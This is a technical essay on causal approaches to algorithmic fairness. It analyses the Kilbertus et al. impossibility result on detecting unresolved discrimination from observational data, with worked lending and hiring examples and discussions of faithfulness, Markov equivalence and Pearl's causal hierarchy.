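In World II, X1 is redundant once A and X2 are known, and the task is to find the chance that Y = 1 given A and X2. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the record equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how much more probable the record is when Y = 1 than when Y = −1. Writing φ for the density of N(0, 1),

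P(Y = 1 | X2, A) / P(Y = −1 | X2, A) = [σ(2A) / σ(−2A)] × [φ(X2 − 1) / φ(X2 + 1)].

Multiplying by the second ratio is legitimate because the record depends on A only through Y. Both ratios simplify:

- σ(2A) / σ(−2A) = e^(2A), since σ(z) / σ(−z) = e^z for every z.
- φ(X2 − 1) / φ(X2 + 1) = e^(2·X2), since −(X2 − 1)²/2 + (X2 + 1)²/2 = 2·X2.

The odds are therefore e^(2(A + X2)). Odds of e^z correspond to a probability of σ(z), so

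P(Y = 1 | X2, A) = σ(2(A + X2)) = σ(2·X1).

The optimal score is again R\* = X1.

A record of X2 = 0.5 multiplies a person's odds by 2.7 in either group. In group 1, the odds before seeing the record are 7.4 to 1, and the record raises them to about 20 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. In group −1, the odds start at 0.14 to 1, and the same record raises them to only 0.37 to 1, or a probability of 0.27. Adding A to the record accounts for these different starting odds.

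### Why the records agree

Any joint distribution of A, Y and R\* splits into three factors:

P(A, Y, R\*) = P(A) · P(R\* | A) · P(Y | A, R\*).

If each factor is the same in both worlds, so is the product.

- **P(A).** Each group contains half the population in both worlds.
- **P(R\* | A).** In World I this is the mixture in step 2 of the recipe. In World II, R\* = A + X2, and X2 is Y plus standard normal noise. Someone in group a has Y = 1 with probability σ(2a), which puts the score in N(a + 1, 1), and otherwise has a score from N(a − 1, 1). This is the same mixture.
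- **P(Y | A, R\*).** The probability that Y = 1 is σ(2R\*) in World I by construction, and in World II by the calculation with Bayes' rule.

In both worlds, X1 = R\* and X2 = R\* − A, so the features cannot help distinguish them. The joint distribution of A, Y, X1, X2 and R\* is therefore the same in both.

We can now explain the unusual recipe for wealth in World I. In World II, a person's value of Y determines which of the two bell curves the score comes from. In World I, the curve is chosen at random, and Y is then drawn afresh with probability σ(2·X1), regardless of which curve was chosen. This is exactly the probability that a person with that X1 came from the upper curve, so replacing Y with the new draw leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

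The argument does not depend on normal distributions. For any binary label Y, neither A nor the features carry further information about Y once R\* is known. Any archive could therefore have come from a world in which A influences some quantity equal to R\*, this quantity alone determines the chance that Y = 1, and the remaining features depend only on A and this quantity. So an optimal score can always be explained by a world like World I, whether or not anything like wealth actually exists.

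The auditor sees two applicants in the archive. One belongs to group 1 and has X1 = 0.5 and X2 = −0.5. The other belongs to group −1 and has X1 = 0.5 and X2 = 1.5. Both have R\* = 0.5 and repay with probability 0.73. In World I, they are equally wealthy and the lender treats them alike. In World II, the second applicant has a much better record, but group membership cancels the advantage.

An intervention would distinguish the two worlds, although no passive observation can. Setting X1 to 1 for everybody would raise the repayment rate to 88% in World I, where wealth causes repayment. In World II the rate would stay at 50%, because X1 does not affect Y.

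### How the two scores fare on statistical criteria

The optimal equal-odds predictor is R̃ = X2 in both worlds. In World II, X2 is the record, which has the same distribution in both groups once Y is fixed, so it satisfies separation. The likelihood ratio e^(2·X2) rises with X2, so within each group, no rule based on the available data finds more good payers at a given false positive rate than accepting everyone whose X2 exceeds a threshold. The achievable combinations of true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, so a single threshold on X2 gives the best result that separation permits. The two worlds have the same joint distribution, so X2 is also optimal in World I, where it is wealth with a correction for race.

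The table shows how both scores do on the three criteria, with group 1 first wherever the groups differ.

| Criterion | R\* = X1 | R̃ = X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | fails: average scores 1.76 and −1.76 | fails: average scores 0.76 and −0.76 |
| Separation | fails: average scores 2 and 0 among people with Y = 1 | holds: average score 1 in both groups among people with Y = 1 |
| Sufficiency | holds: at a score of 0.5, 73% have Y = 1 in both groups | fails: at a score of 0.5, 95% and 27% have Y = 1 |

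R\* severely violates separation. Good payers in group −1 have the same score distribution, N(0, 1), as bad payers in group 1. A lender who accepts everyone with a score above zero, which means a better than even chance of repayment, accepts 98% of the good payers in group 1 and 50% of those in group −1. The lender also accepts 50% of the bad payers in group 1 and 2% of those in group −1.

Separation also reduces accuracy here. Accepting people with R\* above zero is correct for 92% of the population, while the best rule based on R̃ is correct for only 84%. That is worse than ignoring all features and accepting exactly the members of group 1, which is correct for 88%.

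Hardt and colleagues also pointed out that, in this example, two fixed thresholds on R\* are enough to satisfy separation, without any random decisions. If the threshold is two points lower for group −1 than for group 1, the decisions are the same as with a single threshold on X2. They warned against treating sufficiency as protection because, in their view, a score that satisfies it may simply reflect all the predictive value of group membership, as R\* does in World II.

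These figures are the same in both worlds. An auditor who condemns R\* for its error rates in World II must, to be consistent, also condemn a score based on wealth in World I. Hardt and colleagues added that seeing the features helps little, because the columns are only numbers linked by X1 = A + X2 until somebody interprets them or makes a causal assumption.

### From equal records to different verdicts

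To finish the proof, Kilbertus and colleagues take X1 as the resolving variable and conclude that R\* exhibits unresolved discrimination in World II but not in World I. They are right about World I, where the score uses only wealth as input, so X1 blocks every directed path from race to the score.

For World II, the verdict does not follow from the equations in the proof. The last of them is R\* = X1, just as in World I. By the convention in the same paper, the arrows into a predictor come from its inputs, so the only arrow into R\* comes from X1. Two directed paths then lead from A to the score:

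- A → X1 → R\*
- A → Y → X2 → X1 → R\*

X1 lies between the ends of both. If X1 is resolving, it blocks them, and R\* exhibits no unresolved discrimination in World II either.

The drawing that accompanies the proof is correct only if the score has different inputs. In the caption, Kilbertus and colleagues attribute the unresolved discrimination in World II to the paths marked in red. A path that avoids X1 can reach the score only through A or X2, so the score must use at least one of those variables directly. The formula that Hardt and colleagues had used for the same world, R\* = A + X2, uses both. Under that formula, the paths A → R\* and A → Y → X2 → R\* are open, so the verdict of unresolved discrimination is right. In the later thesis, Kilbertus repeated the proof with R\* = X1 and kept the caption about the red paths.

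The proof for R\* therefore relies on a difference in how the two scores are computed. In World I the lender's program reads X1, and in World II it reads A and X2 and adds them. Because X1 = A + X2 on every record, each applicant gets the same score from both programs. (This exact relation also violates faithfulness.) Optimality determines the score on each record but not which columns a program uses to compute it.

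Taken literally, the theorem still holds, because two causal models with the same joint distribution have different verdicts and no observational criterion can be right about both. But this version of the argument does not use the contrast between wealth and a driving record. In World I, a program could also compute the score as A + X2, which would open the path A → R\* there too. The table gives the verdict for each combination, including those for R̃.

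| Score and its inputs | Resolving variable | World I | World II |
|---|---|---|---|
| R\* = X1 | X1 | no unresolved discrimination | no unresolved discrimination |
| R\* = A + X2 | X1 | unresolved discrimination | unresolved discrimination |
| R̃ = X2 | X1 | unresolved discrimination | unresolved discrimination |
| R̃ = X2 | Y | unresolved discrimination | no unresolved discrimination |

If the inputs to R\* stay the same, no other choice of resolving variables would distinguish the two worlds. If the program reads A, the arrow A → R\* is open whichever variables count as resolving. If it does not read A, it must use X1, and both worlds contain the path A → X1 → R\*, which only X1 can block.

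How much this weakens the result depends on what the auditor can see. An outsider who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the program takes race as an input, but an auditor with access to the program can check. That check would settle the verdict on R\* in this example without any knowledge of how wealth, race and repayment are related in society, even though the two stories were supposed to show that such knowledge was necessary.

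### What the intuition responds to

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, explains that the two situations feel so different because the arrow between the feature and the label points in opposite directions. Wealth is a cause of repayment, so using it to predict repayment makes sense. In World II, X1 is an effect of both race and Y, and using it brings in information about race that has no causal bearing on Y.

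This captures the difference between the worlds, but unresolved discrimination does not depend on it. Definition 1 concerns only the paths from A to the score, and it gives the same result whether X1 causes Y or Y causes X1. A general ban on predicting from effects would not be sensible either. Doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms, which are effects, and the driving record that seemed a fair input in World II is also an effect of Y.

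A simpler explanation is that people would not give X1 the same label in both worlds. A lender might defend wealth as a legitimate consideration, but a column that combines a driving record with a bonus for belonging to a favored race is much harder to defend. If X1 is resolving in World I and not in World II, then R\* = X1 exhibits unresolved discrimination only in World II, as intuition suggests, and the program's inputs are the same in both.

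However, Kilbertus and colleagues stated a different theorem, because they assumed that the resolving variables were fixed beforehand. This version may be closer to an auditor's real difficulty. Before deciding whether race influences a column in an acceptable way, an auditor needs to know how the column was produced, and the joint distribution does not contain this information.

### Completing the proof

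Kilbertus and colleagues treat the case of R̃ as immediate once they have shown that R̃ = X2. But if X1 is the only resolving variable, R̃ exhibits unresolved discrimination in both worlds, because the path A → X2 → R̃ in World I and the path A → Y → X2 → R̃ in World II both avoid X1.

The verdicts do differ if Y is the resolving variable. In World II, the only directed path from A to the score is A → Y → X2 → R̃, and Y blocks it. In World I, no arrow leaves Y, so Y blocks no path, and A → X2 → R̃ and A → X1 → X2 → R̃ stay open. The program reads the same column in both worlds, with the same resolving variable. The two worlds therefore prove the theorem for R̃ without any assumption about hidden differences between programs.

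The open paths in World I also affect scores. Changing A from −1 to 1 raises wealth by 3.52 points on average, and the correction removes 2 of those points, leaving a difference of 1.52 points in R̃. The average difference in World II is also 1.52 points, but there it arises entirely from A's influence on Y. Choosing Y as the resolving variable means accepting that influence, which might be reasonable when Y is a disease more common in one sex but unreasonable when Y is an employer's biased assessment of staff.

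For R\*, a smaller example closes the gap. Let A be an applicant's religion, and let X record whether the applicant volunteers for a religious charity. Suppose that volunteers repay their loans more often than other people and that religion makes no further difference. The optimal score then depends on X alone, and the lender's program reads only that column. There are two possible histories:

- Religion leads people to volunteer, so the graph contains A → X → R\*.
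- Volunteering leads people to adopt the religion, so the graph contains X → A and X → R\*.

Both histories can produce the same records, because P(A)·P(X | A) and P(X)·P(A | X) are two ways of writing the same joint distribution, and repayment depends on X in the same way in both histories. Suppose there are no resolving variables. Then R\* exhibits unresolved discrimination in the first history but not in the second, where no directed path leads from religion to the score. Since the inputs and the resolving variables are the same in both histories, this difference proves the theorem for R\*.

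The example works because people can change their religion and the archive does not record whether the volunteering or the religion came first. It would not work for an attribute fixed at birth, since nothing an applicant does later can cause such an attribute.

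## How far the impossibility reaches

A different pair of histories extends the result for R\* to attributes fixed at birth. This pair also avoids the exact relation X1 = A + X2, which let two different programs compute the same score in the original proof.

An employer scores applicants from two groups of equal size. E = 1 if an applicant completed a training course, X = 1 if the applicant passed an aptitude test, and Y = 1 if the applicant would do the job well. Everyone involved agrees that E is a resolving variable and that X is not.

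### One score with two possible histories

In the training-first history, people take the course before the test. 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 complete the course. The course teaches what the test measures, so 90% of trained people and 30% of untrained people pass, whatever their group. The graph is A → E → X.

In the test-first history, people take the test before the course, and its questions favour group 1. The pass rate is 78% in group 1 and 54% in group 0. Passing and belonging to group 1 each make people more likely to complete the course, so the graph has the arrows A → X, A → E and X → E. In group 1, the completion rate is 12/13 (about 0.92) for people who passed and 4/11 (0.36) for people who failed. In group 0, the rates are 2/3 (0.67) and 2/23 (0.09). These fractions come from applying Bayes' rule to the training-first history.

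Each row of the table multiplies the probabilities in the order the events happen. The two histories produce the same share of people in every row.

| Group | Course | Test | Training-first | Test-first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | completed | pass | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.78 × 12/13 | 0.36 |
| A = 1 | completed | fail | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.22 × 4/11 | 0.04 |
| A = 1 | not completed | pass | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.78 × 1/13 | 0.03 |
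| A = 1 | not completed | fail | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.22 × 7/11 | 0.07 |
| A = 0 | completed | pass | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.54 × 2/3 | 0.18 |
| A = 0 | completed | fail | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.46 × 2/23 | 0.02 |
| A = 0 | not completed | pass | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.54 × 1/3 | 0.09 |
| A = 0 | not completed | fail | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.46 × 21/23 | 0.21 |

In both histories, 70% of people who pass the test and 20% of those who fail would do the job well, regardless of group or training. R\* is therefore 0.7 for a pass and 0.2 for a fail, and the employer's program uses only X. Since all eight combinations of A, E and X occur, no formula whose output depends on A or E could give the same scores.

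In the training-first history, the only directed path from group to score is A → E → X → R\*, and E blocks it. In the test-first history, the path A → X → R\* is open, so the same program exhibits unresolved discrimination even though it uses the same column.

An experiment on the course would distinguish the histories. In the training-first history, putting everyone through the course would raise the pass rate from 66% to 90%, and closing the course would lower it to 30%. In the test-first history, the pass rate would stay at 66% either way, because people take the test before the course.

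Without an experiment, an auditor might compare the groups within each level of the resolving variable. According to Kilbertus and colleagues, Bickel used this method and concluded that Berkeley admitted a smaller share of its female applicants because women had applied to more competitive departments. An auditor who used it here would clear the employer. The average score is 0.59 in group 1 and 0.47 in group 0, but in both groups 90% of trained people and 30% of untrained people pass. The auditor would conclude that training explains the whole gap, which is true in the training-first history but false in the test-first history, where training explains none of it.

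### What the wording of the theorem covers

The word "generally" in the theorem allows for joint distributions that do determine whether R\* exhibits unresolved discrimination. Suppose every combination of group and features occurs, so that R\* has only one formula. If the formula depends on A, because people with identical features have different outcomes in the two groups, then the program must use A, and R\* exhibits unresolved discrimination under every possible history. If the formula depends only on resolving variables, those variables block every path from A to R\*, so R\* exhibits no unresolved discrimination under any history. The history matters only when the formula depends on a non-resolving feature but not on A, as with the aptitude test.

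The theorem also takes the resolving variables as given, which was awkward for X1 in the original example. In the test-first history, removing the "resolving" label from training would change nothing, since E lies on no path to the score. This answers a similar objection someone might raise here, that training deserves the label less in that history because a slanted test influences who completes the course.

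The verdicts on the two histories would agree if people made certain other choices about which variables count as resolving. If they accepted the test as resolving, neither history would contain unresolved discrimination, and if they accepted no variable, both would. An auditor who can settle whether the test is legitimate may therefore not need to know which history is true.

The theorem applies to every observational criterion, however elaborate. Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point about fairness measures in general, which cannot by themselves distinguish the causal mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. The theorem does not cover facts about how the records were produced. Knowing the dates of the course and the test would settle this case, because a later event cannot influence an earlier one. Even if the archive included the dates, the auditor would have to add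 the assumption that causes precede effects. Inspecting the program would have settled the verdict on R\* in the original proof, but it does not help here.

### Markov equivalence and faithfulness

A causal graph implies certain independences regardless of the numbers in its equations. In the chain A → E → X, for instance, A and X are independent given E. The reversed chain A ← E ← X and the fork A ← E → X imply exactly the same independence, so the three graphs are Markov equivalent. The collider A → E ← X is not equivalent to them, because there A and X are independent overall but usually dependent given E. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them.

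The two histories of religion and volunteering are Markov equivalent, since they differ only in the direction of one arrow and neither contains a collider. The training-first and test-first histories are not Markov equivalent. The test-first graph has an arrow between every pair of A, E and X, so it implies no independence among them, even though A and X are independent given E in the records.

A distribution is faithful to a graph if it contains no independences beyond those the graph implies. Leaving R\* aside, the records are faithful to the training-first graph but not to the test-first graph, where the extra independence results from two influences that cancel. Before we know whether someone completed the course, the odds that they passed the test are 3.55 to 1 in group 1 and 1.17 to 1 in group 0. Learning that they completed it multiplies the odds by 2.54 in group 1 and by 7.67 in group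 0, where hardly anyone completes the course after failing the test. The odds become 9 to 1 in both groups. For people who did not complete the course, a second cancellation gives odds of 3 to 7 in both groups. The test-first history has seven probabilities that could take any value, and the extra independence requires them to satisfy both equalities exactly.

Both worlds in the original proof violate faithfulness. In World I an arrow runs from A to X2, but the two are independent given Y. In World II an arrow runs from A to Y, but the two are independent given X1. World I also has a second violation, because the exact relation between the features means that A and X2 together determine X1. Once A and X2 are known, X1 adds no information about Y, even though an arrow runs from X1 to Y. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their two graphs are not Markov equivalent and that faithfulness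 must fail for the distributions to match.

### The objection that such coincidences have probability zero

If somebody drew the seven probabilities of a test-first history at random, both equations would hold exactly with probability zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) proved that unfaithful distributions have probability zero in this sense for linear models with normal noise, and Meek (1995) proved it for variables with finitely many values. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, proved a related result without restricting the type of distribution. For any graph, an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful distribution faithful, but a small enough change never makes a faithful distribution unfaithful.

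Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, describe the probability-zero argument as perhaps the most powerful defence of assuming faithfulness. The argument is also an objection to the impossibility result. An auditor who finds that A and X are exactly independent given E has good reason to believe the training-first history, which guarantees this independence, over the test-first history, which produces it only through a coincidence of probability zero.

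The objection does not refute the theorem, which needs only one pair of models, and the volunteering pair involves no coincidence between religion, volunteering and repayment. For attributes fixed at birth, however, the objection could mean that the result has little practical importance.

### Near-coincidences in finite archives

One reply is that archives are finite, and in a finite archive a near-coincidence can look just like an exact one. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) give a smoking study as an example in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*. An unrecorded factor raises smoking with a coefficient of 0.9 and lowers disease with a coefficient of 0.8, while smoking raises disease with a coefficient of 0.72. Since 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, smoking and disease are uncorrelated, although smoking is very harmful. If smoking's effect on disease had a coefficient of 0.73, the distribution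 would be faithful, but the correlation would be only 0.01.

Robins and colleagues explain that, under faithfulness, some procedures for finding causes are pointwise consistent, meaning that in any particular faithful world they become reliable once the sample is large enough. But Robins and colleagues proved that no procedure is uniformly consistent. The necessary sample size varies from world to world without upper limit, so no sample size guarantees even an approximately correct answer. Spirtes and Zhang note in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) that this holds even if there are no unmeasured common causes.

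A small change is enough to make the test-first history faithful. If 70% of the group 0 members who passed the test went on to complete the course, rather than two thirds, the pass rate among people without training would be 30% in group 1 and 27.8% in group 0. In an archive of 2,000 people, the standard error of this difference is almost 4 percentage points, so an auditor would be unlikely to notice it. The archive would have to include about 24,000 people for the difference to reach two standard errors, and even more for a smaller departure from the coincidence. The direct influence of group on the test remains 24 percentage points in all these cases.

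In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) found that near-coincidences were common in randomly generated linear models. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each density of arrows, drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and looked at partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related once certain others are held constant. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 90% of the models had a partial correlation within 0.01 of zero that the graph did not force to be zero. About 70% had one within 0.001 of zero. Near-coincidences were more common in denser graphs.

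These percentages overstate the danger for any one question. Uhler and colleagues counted a ten-variable model if even one of its 11,520 partial correlations was too close to zero, including cases where an arrow was merely weak. An auditor of the employer needs only the relation between A and X given E. Uhler and colleagues analyse a three-variable graph with the same shape as the test-first history, in which this partial correlation is zero when the coefficient of A → X equals the product of the coefficients of A → E and X → E. If we draw the three coefficients uniformly, the partial correlation is within 0.01 of zero in only about 1.4% of cases. Uhler and colleagues also point out that the difficulty disappears when the order of the variables is known.

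A stronger assumption, called strong faithfulness, restores the guarantee. It requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some positive threshold. Zhang and Spirtes show that uniformly consistent procedures then exist, however small the threshold. But the assumption now excludes a nonzero share of possible worlds, and simulations by Uhler and colleagues show that this share is often large. Spirtes and Zhang propose a weaker condition, k-triangle-faithfulness, under which the procedure sometimes returns "undecided".

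Finite samples therefore give auditors a good reason for caution, but they do not answer the objection as stated. The theorem assumes that the auditor knows the joint distribution exactly, and an auditor with that knowledge could tell every near-coincidence from an exact one.

### Predictors as exact functions of their inputs

Kilbertus and colleagues offer a different reply. They argue that violations of faithfulness are not pathological, because they arise naturally when people design predictors.

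This is right for the predictor itself, and optimality alone is enough to show it. In the training-first graph, A influences Y along the path A → E → X → Y, and R\* is a side branch from X. Holding R\* constant does not block that path, so the graph does not imply that A and Y are independent given R\*. They are still independent given R\*, because R\* satisfies sufficiency. The same holds for any optimal predictor of a yes-or-no label whenever A influences Y. Designers can also make paths cancel on purpose, as in the hiring score R = X + 10·A.

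But the auditor does not need to assume faithfulness for the predictor. The auditor can see from the program which columns it reads, and so can leave R out, assume faithfulness only for A, E, X and Y, and add the predictor afterwards. The coincidence in the test-first history is among A, E and X, which the employer did not design. R\* is an exact function of X, but that does not make this coincidence more likely.

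The reply is stronger when the features are designed, because the probability-zero argument treats the numbers in a model as if they came from a random draw, which is a poor description of numbers that somebody has tuned. A test publisher who adjusts raw scores for group would create an exact relation like X2 = X1 − A. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window, so that the window and the room temperature are independent even though cold air is coming in. The course provider could similarly adjust its admissions until its graduates from both groups had the same pass rate. This would produce the equation for trained people in the test-first history, but not the one for untrained people.

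### Hidden common causes

When some variables are unrecorded, the same data can fit opposite verdicts without any coincidence. Suppose the records showed that, among trained people, group 0 passed the test more often than group 1. Group might influence the test result directly, which would be unresolved discrimination. Alternatively, the course might come before the test, and diligence, which nobody recorded, might help people both complete the course and pass the test. If members of group 0 faced more obstacles to completing the course, those who completed it would be unusually diligent, and they would pass more often even if group influenced the test result only through training.

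A history with the direct influence can produce exactly the same records as the diligence history, without finely balanced numbers in either. An auditor who assumes faithfulness may then be unable to tell the two apart, even with unlimited records. Hidden causes are therefore the strongest reply to the probability-zero objection. This reply goes beyond the original proof, in which every variable in the graph is recorded and the noise terms are independent. But few archives record everything that matters, and Kilbertus describes unmeasured common causes as one frequent way an assumed causal graph can be wrong.

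### The causal hierarchy theorem

The result about unresolved discrimination is a special case of a wider gap between observing and intervening. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing questions into three layers. The first concerns what we would observe, such as the pass rate among people who took a training course. The second concerns what would happen under an intervention, such as the pass rate if everyone took the course. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a particular applicant who failed without the course would have passed with it.

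For a given causal model, a higher layer collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the probability of any collapse is zero for a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution. The second layer in fact never collapses into the first. For any model in which the variables are related, Bareinboim and colleagues construct another with the same joint distribution, in which a single hidden variable determines all the recorded ones. For the employer's records, the hidden variable would be a lottery with eight outcomes, one for each row of the table. Each person draws a group, a training status and a test result together, and intervening on one does not change the others.

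Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the theorem that does not rely on probabilities. They found that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a set that is negligible in a standard mathematical sense. Negligibility can therefore be used to argue either for or against inferring causes from data. Coincidences are negligible among the distributions that a known graph can produce, but when the graph is unknown and hidden causes are unrestricted, the negligible models are those whose causal effects we could read off from data. Bareinboim and colleagues caution that their theorem does not rule out causal inference in general, since assumptions such as faithfulness often allow researchers to recover parts of the graph.

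The hierarchy theorem does not by itself imply the result of Kilbertus and colleagues. It guarantees that observational data cannot answer some questions about interventions, but not that the existence of an unblocked path is one of those questions. Interventions, the second layer of the hierarchy, can also fail to reveal a path. With the admissions office's unrecorded coin, for example, intervening on gender would not have changed the admission rate.

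The lottery does, however, show how broadly "generally" applies. A lottery could have produced any joint distribution in which R\* needs a non-resolving feature and does not need A, and then no directed path leads from A to the score. A history in which A directly influences that feature could also have produced the same distribution. If A and the feature are independent in the records, the influence can cancel across people, as it did with the admissions coin. An auditor who can rule out neither hidden causes nor such cancellation therefore cannot tell from any distribution of this kind, carefully constructed or not, whether the predictor discriminates.

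## Causal assumptions that decide the question

Kilbertus and colleagues mention that, under established conditions, observational data do settle whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. They name faithfulness but do not state a result. The assumptions an auditor could add to the joint distribution range from a complete causal graph, which makes the data unnecessary, down to the single assumption that no recorded variable causes A. All except the complete graph also require assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

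### Tracing paths in a known graph

Suppose the auditor has a causal graph of A and the features, a list of the columns the program reads, and a list of the resolving variables. Four steps then give the verdict:

1. Add R to the graph, with an arrow from every column the program reads.
2. Delete the resolving variables and every arrow attached to them.
3. Mark each variable that an arrow from A reaches, then each variable that an arrow from a marked variable reaches, and continue until there is nothing new to mark.
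4. If R has a mark, it exhibits unresolved discrimination. If not, it does not.

In the employer's example, E is a training course that everyone accepts as resolving, X is an aptitude test, and the program uses only X. If the training comes before the test, deleting E leaves A with no arrows, so R is not marked. If the test comes first, the arrow A → X remains after E is deleted, so R is marked.

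None of this uses the joint distribution. Hidden common causes do not matter, because a variable that A does not influence cannot lie on a directed path from A. The graph itself is hard to obtain. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, put the number of possible graphs on ten variables at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. However, an auditor rarely needs the whole graph. One unblocked directed path from A to the predictor is enough to establish unresolved discrimination, though clearing the predictor requires ruling out every such path.

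Plečko and Bareinboim offer a less demanding substitute, the Standard Fairness Model, in which the analyst sorts variables into groups without drawing the arrows within each group. The groups are the protected attribute, variables that may be correlated with it but that it does not influence, mediators, and the outcome. This is often enough to separate direct from indirect influence, but it would not help with the employer, because the course and the test are both mediators and the answer depends on whether A influences the test other than through the course.

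### Knowing what came first

It is easier to agree on when variables took their values than on a causal graph. If the auditor knows the order in which all the variables took their values, any arrow between two of them must run from the earlier to the later. The auditor can then use the joint distribution to determine which arrows exist. An earlier variable U has an arrow to V if V still depends on U when we hold constant everything else that came before V.

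This rule requires that the earlier variables occur in every combination and that each arrow make some difference to the distribution of the variable it points to. The admissions office with the unrecorded coin violates the second condition. The rule does not require faithfulness, so it still holds if two paths happen to cancel.

In the employer's case, knowing whether the course or the test came first is enough to decide the question. If the course came first, A and E both precede the test. In both groups, 90% of trained people and 30% of untrained people pass, so there is no arrow from A to X and the score does not exhibit unresolved discrimination. If the test came first, only A precedes it. The groups' pass rates are 78% and 54%, so there is an arrow from A to X and the score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

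The rule also recovers both worlds of the original proof. It gives World I, where wealth precedes repayment, when the order is A, X1, Y, X2. It gives World II, where a lasting trait precedes the driving record, when the order is A, Y, X2, X1. The order therefore also determines whether R̃ discriminates when Y is the resolving variable.

### A case where the data do fix the answer

Without dates, an auditor has to work from the independences in the records. Three assumptions together make the verdict identifiable:

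- There are no hidden common causes.
- The distribution of A and the features, leaving out R, is faithful to the true graph.
- Nothing recorded causes A.

The last of these is often easy to accept. Education and salary, for example, do not cause a person's sex.

Under faithfulness, all graphs that fit the data are Markov equivalent, so they directly connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between causes that are not directly connected. They can differ only in the direction of other arrows.

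Suppose that one of the fitting graphs contains an unresolved path from A to R. If the program reads A itself, the path is visible in the program and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise the path enters R from some non-resolving feature W, and every variable between A and W is non-resolving too. Among all such paths to W, take a shortest one:

A → V1 → V2 → … → W.

No arrow connects two variables that are not neighbours on this path. Such an arrow would create a cycle if it pointed backwards along the path, and a causal graph cannot contain cycles. If it pointed forwards, it would give a shorter unresolved path, but we chose a shortest one.

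Any other graph that fits the data connects the same pairs of variables, so it contains the same chain, and only the directions of the arrows could differ. The first arrow must run from A to V1, because nothing causes A. There is no arrow between A and V2, since that would be a shortcut. If V2 pointed into V1 in the other graph, then two unconnected variables, A and V2, would both point into V1. They do not in the original graph, and the difference would be detectable in the data. So the arrow runs from V1 to V2. The same argument applied to V1, V2 and V3 fixes the next arrow, and so on down to W.

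Therefore, either every graph that fits the data contains an unresolved path or none does. The auditor can pick any of these graphs and trace its paths to find out which.

In the employer's records, A and X are independent given E but not overall, so there is no arrow between them and the arrows at E do not both point inwards. Since nothing causes A, the only graph left is A → E → X, which clears the employer. This conclusion depends on faithfulness, the assumption that excludes the test-first history.

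In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved the closely related result that, if nothing causes A, every feature is a descendant of A in either all the fitting graphs or none. Their proof also uses a path without shortcuts whose first arrow must leave A. They conclude that training a predictor only on non-descendants of A can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the true graph were known.

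That works for building a fair predictor, but it does not settle whether an existing predictor is counterfactually fair, because a predictor can combine descendants of A so that their effects cancel. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this but do not pursue it. Their proposition also does not cover unresolved discrimination, because it does not include resolving variables. A feature can descend from A in every graph that fits the data and still be harmless if every path from A to it passes through a resolving variable, whose dependence on A people accept. The derivation above handles this case by restricting the search for a shortest path to non-resolving variables.

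The protected attribute A may itself have causes, as religion can. Suppose a lender's program scores applicants using two columns, volunteering for a religious charity and holding an account at a church savings bank, and nobody accepts either as a resolving variable. The two are correlated overall but unrelated among people of the same religion. If both influenced religion and neither influenced the other, they would be unrelated overall. Religion must therefore influence at least one of them, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination, even though the auditor cannot tell through which column.

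### Without faithfulness, presence is easier to show than absence

Many auditors will not want to assume faithfulness, because it rules out exact cancellation. A three-variable example shows exactly what they give up by dropping it while still assuming that nothing causes A and that there are no hidden common causes. In this example, E is a resolving variable and X is not.

If X depends on A both overall and given E, then X exhibits unresolved discrimination. To see why, suppose there were no arrow from A to X. If X influenced E, then A and X would be connected only through a collider, so they would be independent overall. If X did not influence E, any influence of A on X would have to pass through E, so they would be independent given E. Since neither independence holds, there must be an arrow from A to X. Any program that uses X as an input therefore also exhibits unresolved discrimination.

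Both dependences are necessary. Suppose people take a fair test before the course, and 60% of each group pass. In group 1, 90% of those who pass and 60% of those who fail complete the course, while in group 0 the figures are 80% and 20%. Among people who complete the course, 69% of group 1 and 86% of group 0 passed the test. Completing the course is a collider, so X depends on A given E even though A has no influence on X.

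Some audits examine only one half of this pattern. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method for auditing rankings whose formula is secret. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the legitimate features explain, then measures the remaining association between the two. In the example just given, this method would find a remaining association between group and a ranking by test result, and an auditor would also have to compare the overall pass rates to show that the test was fair.

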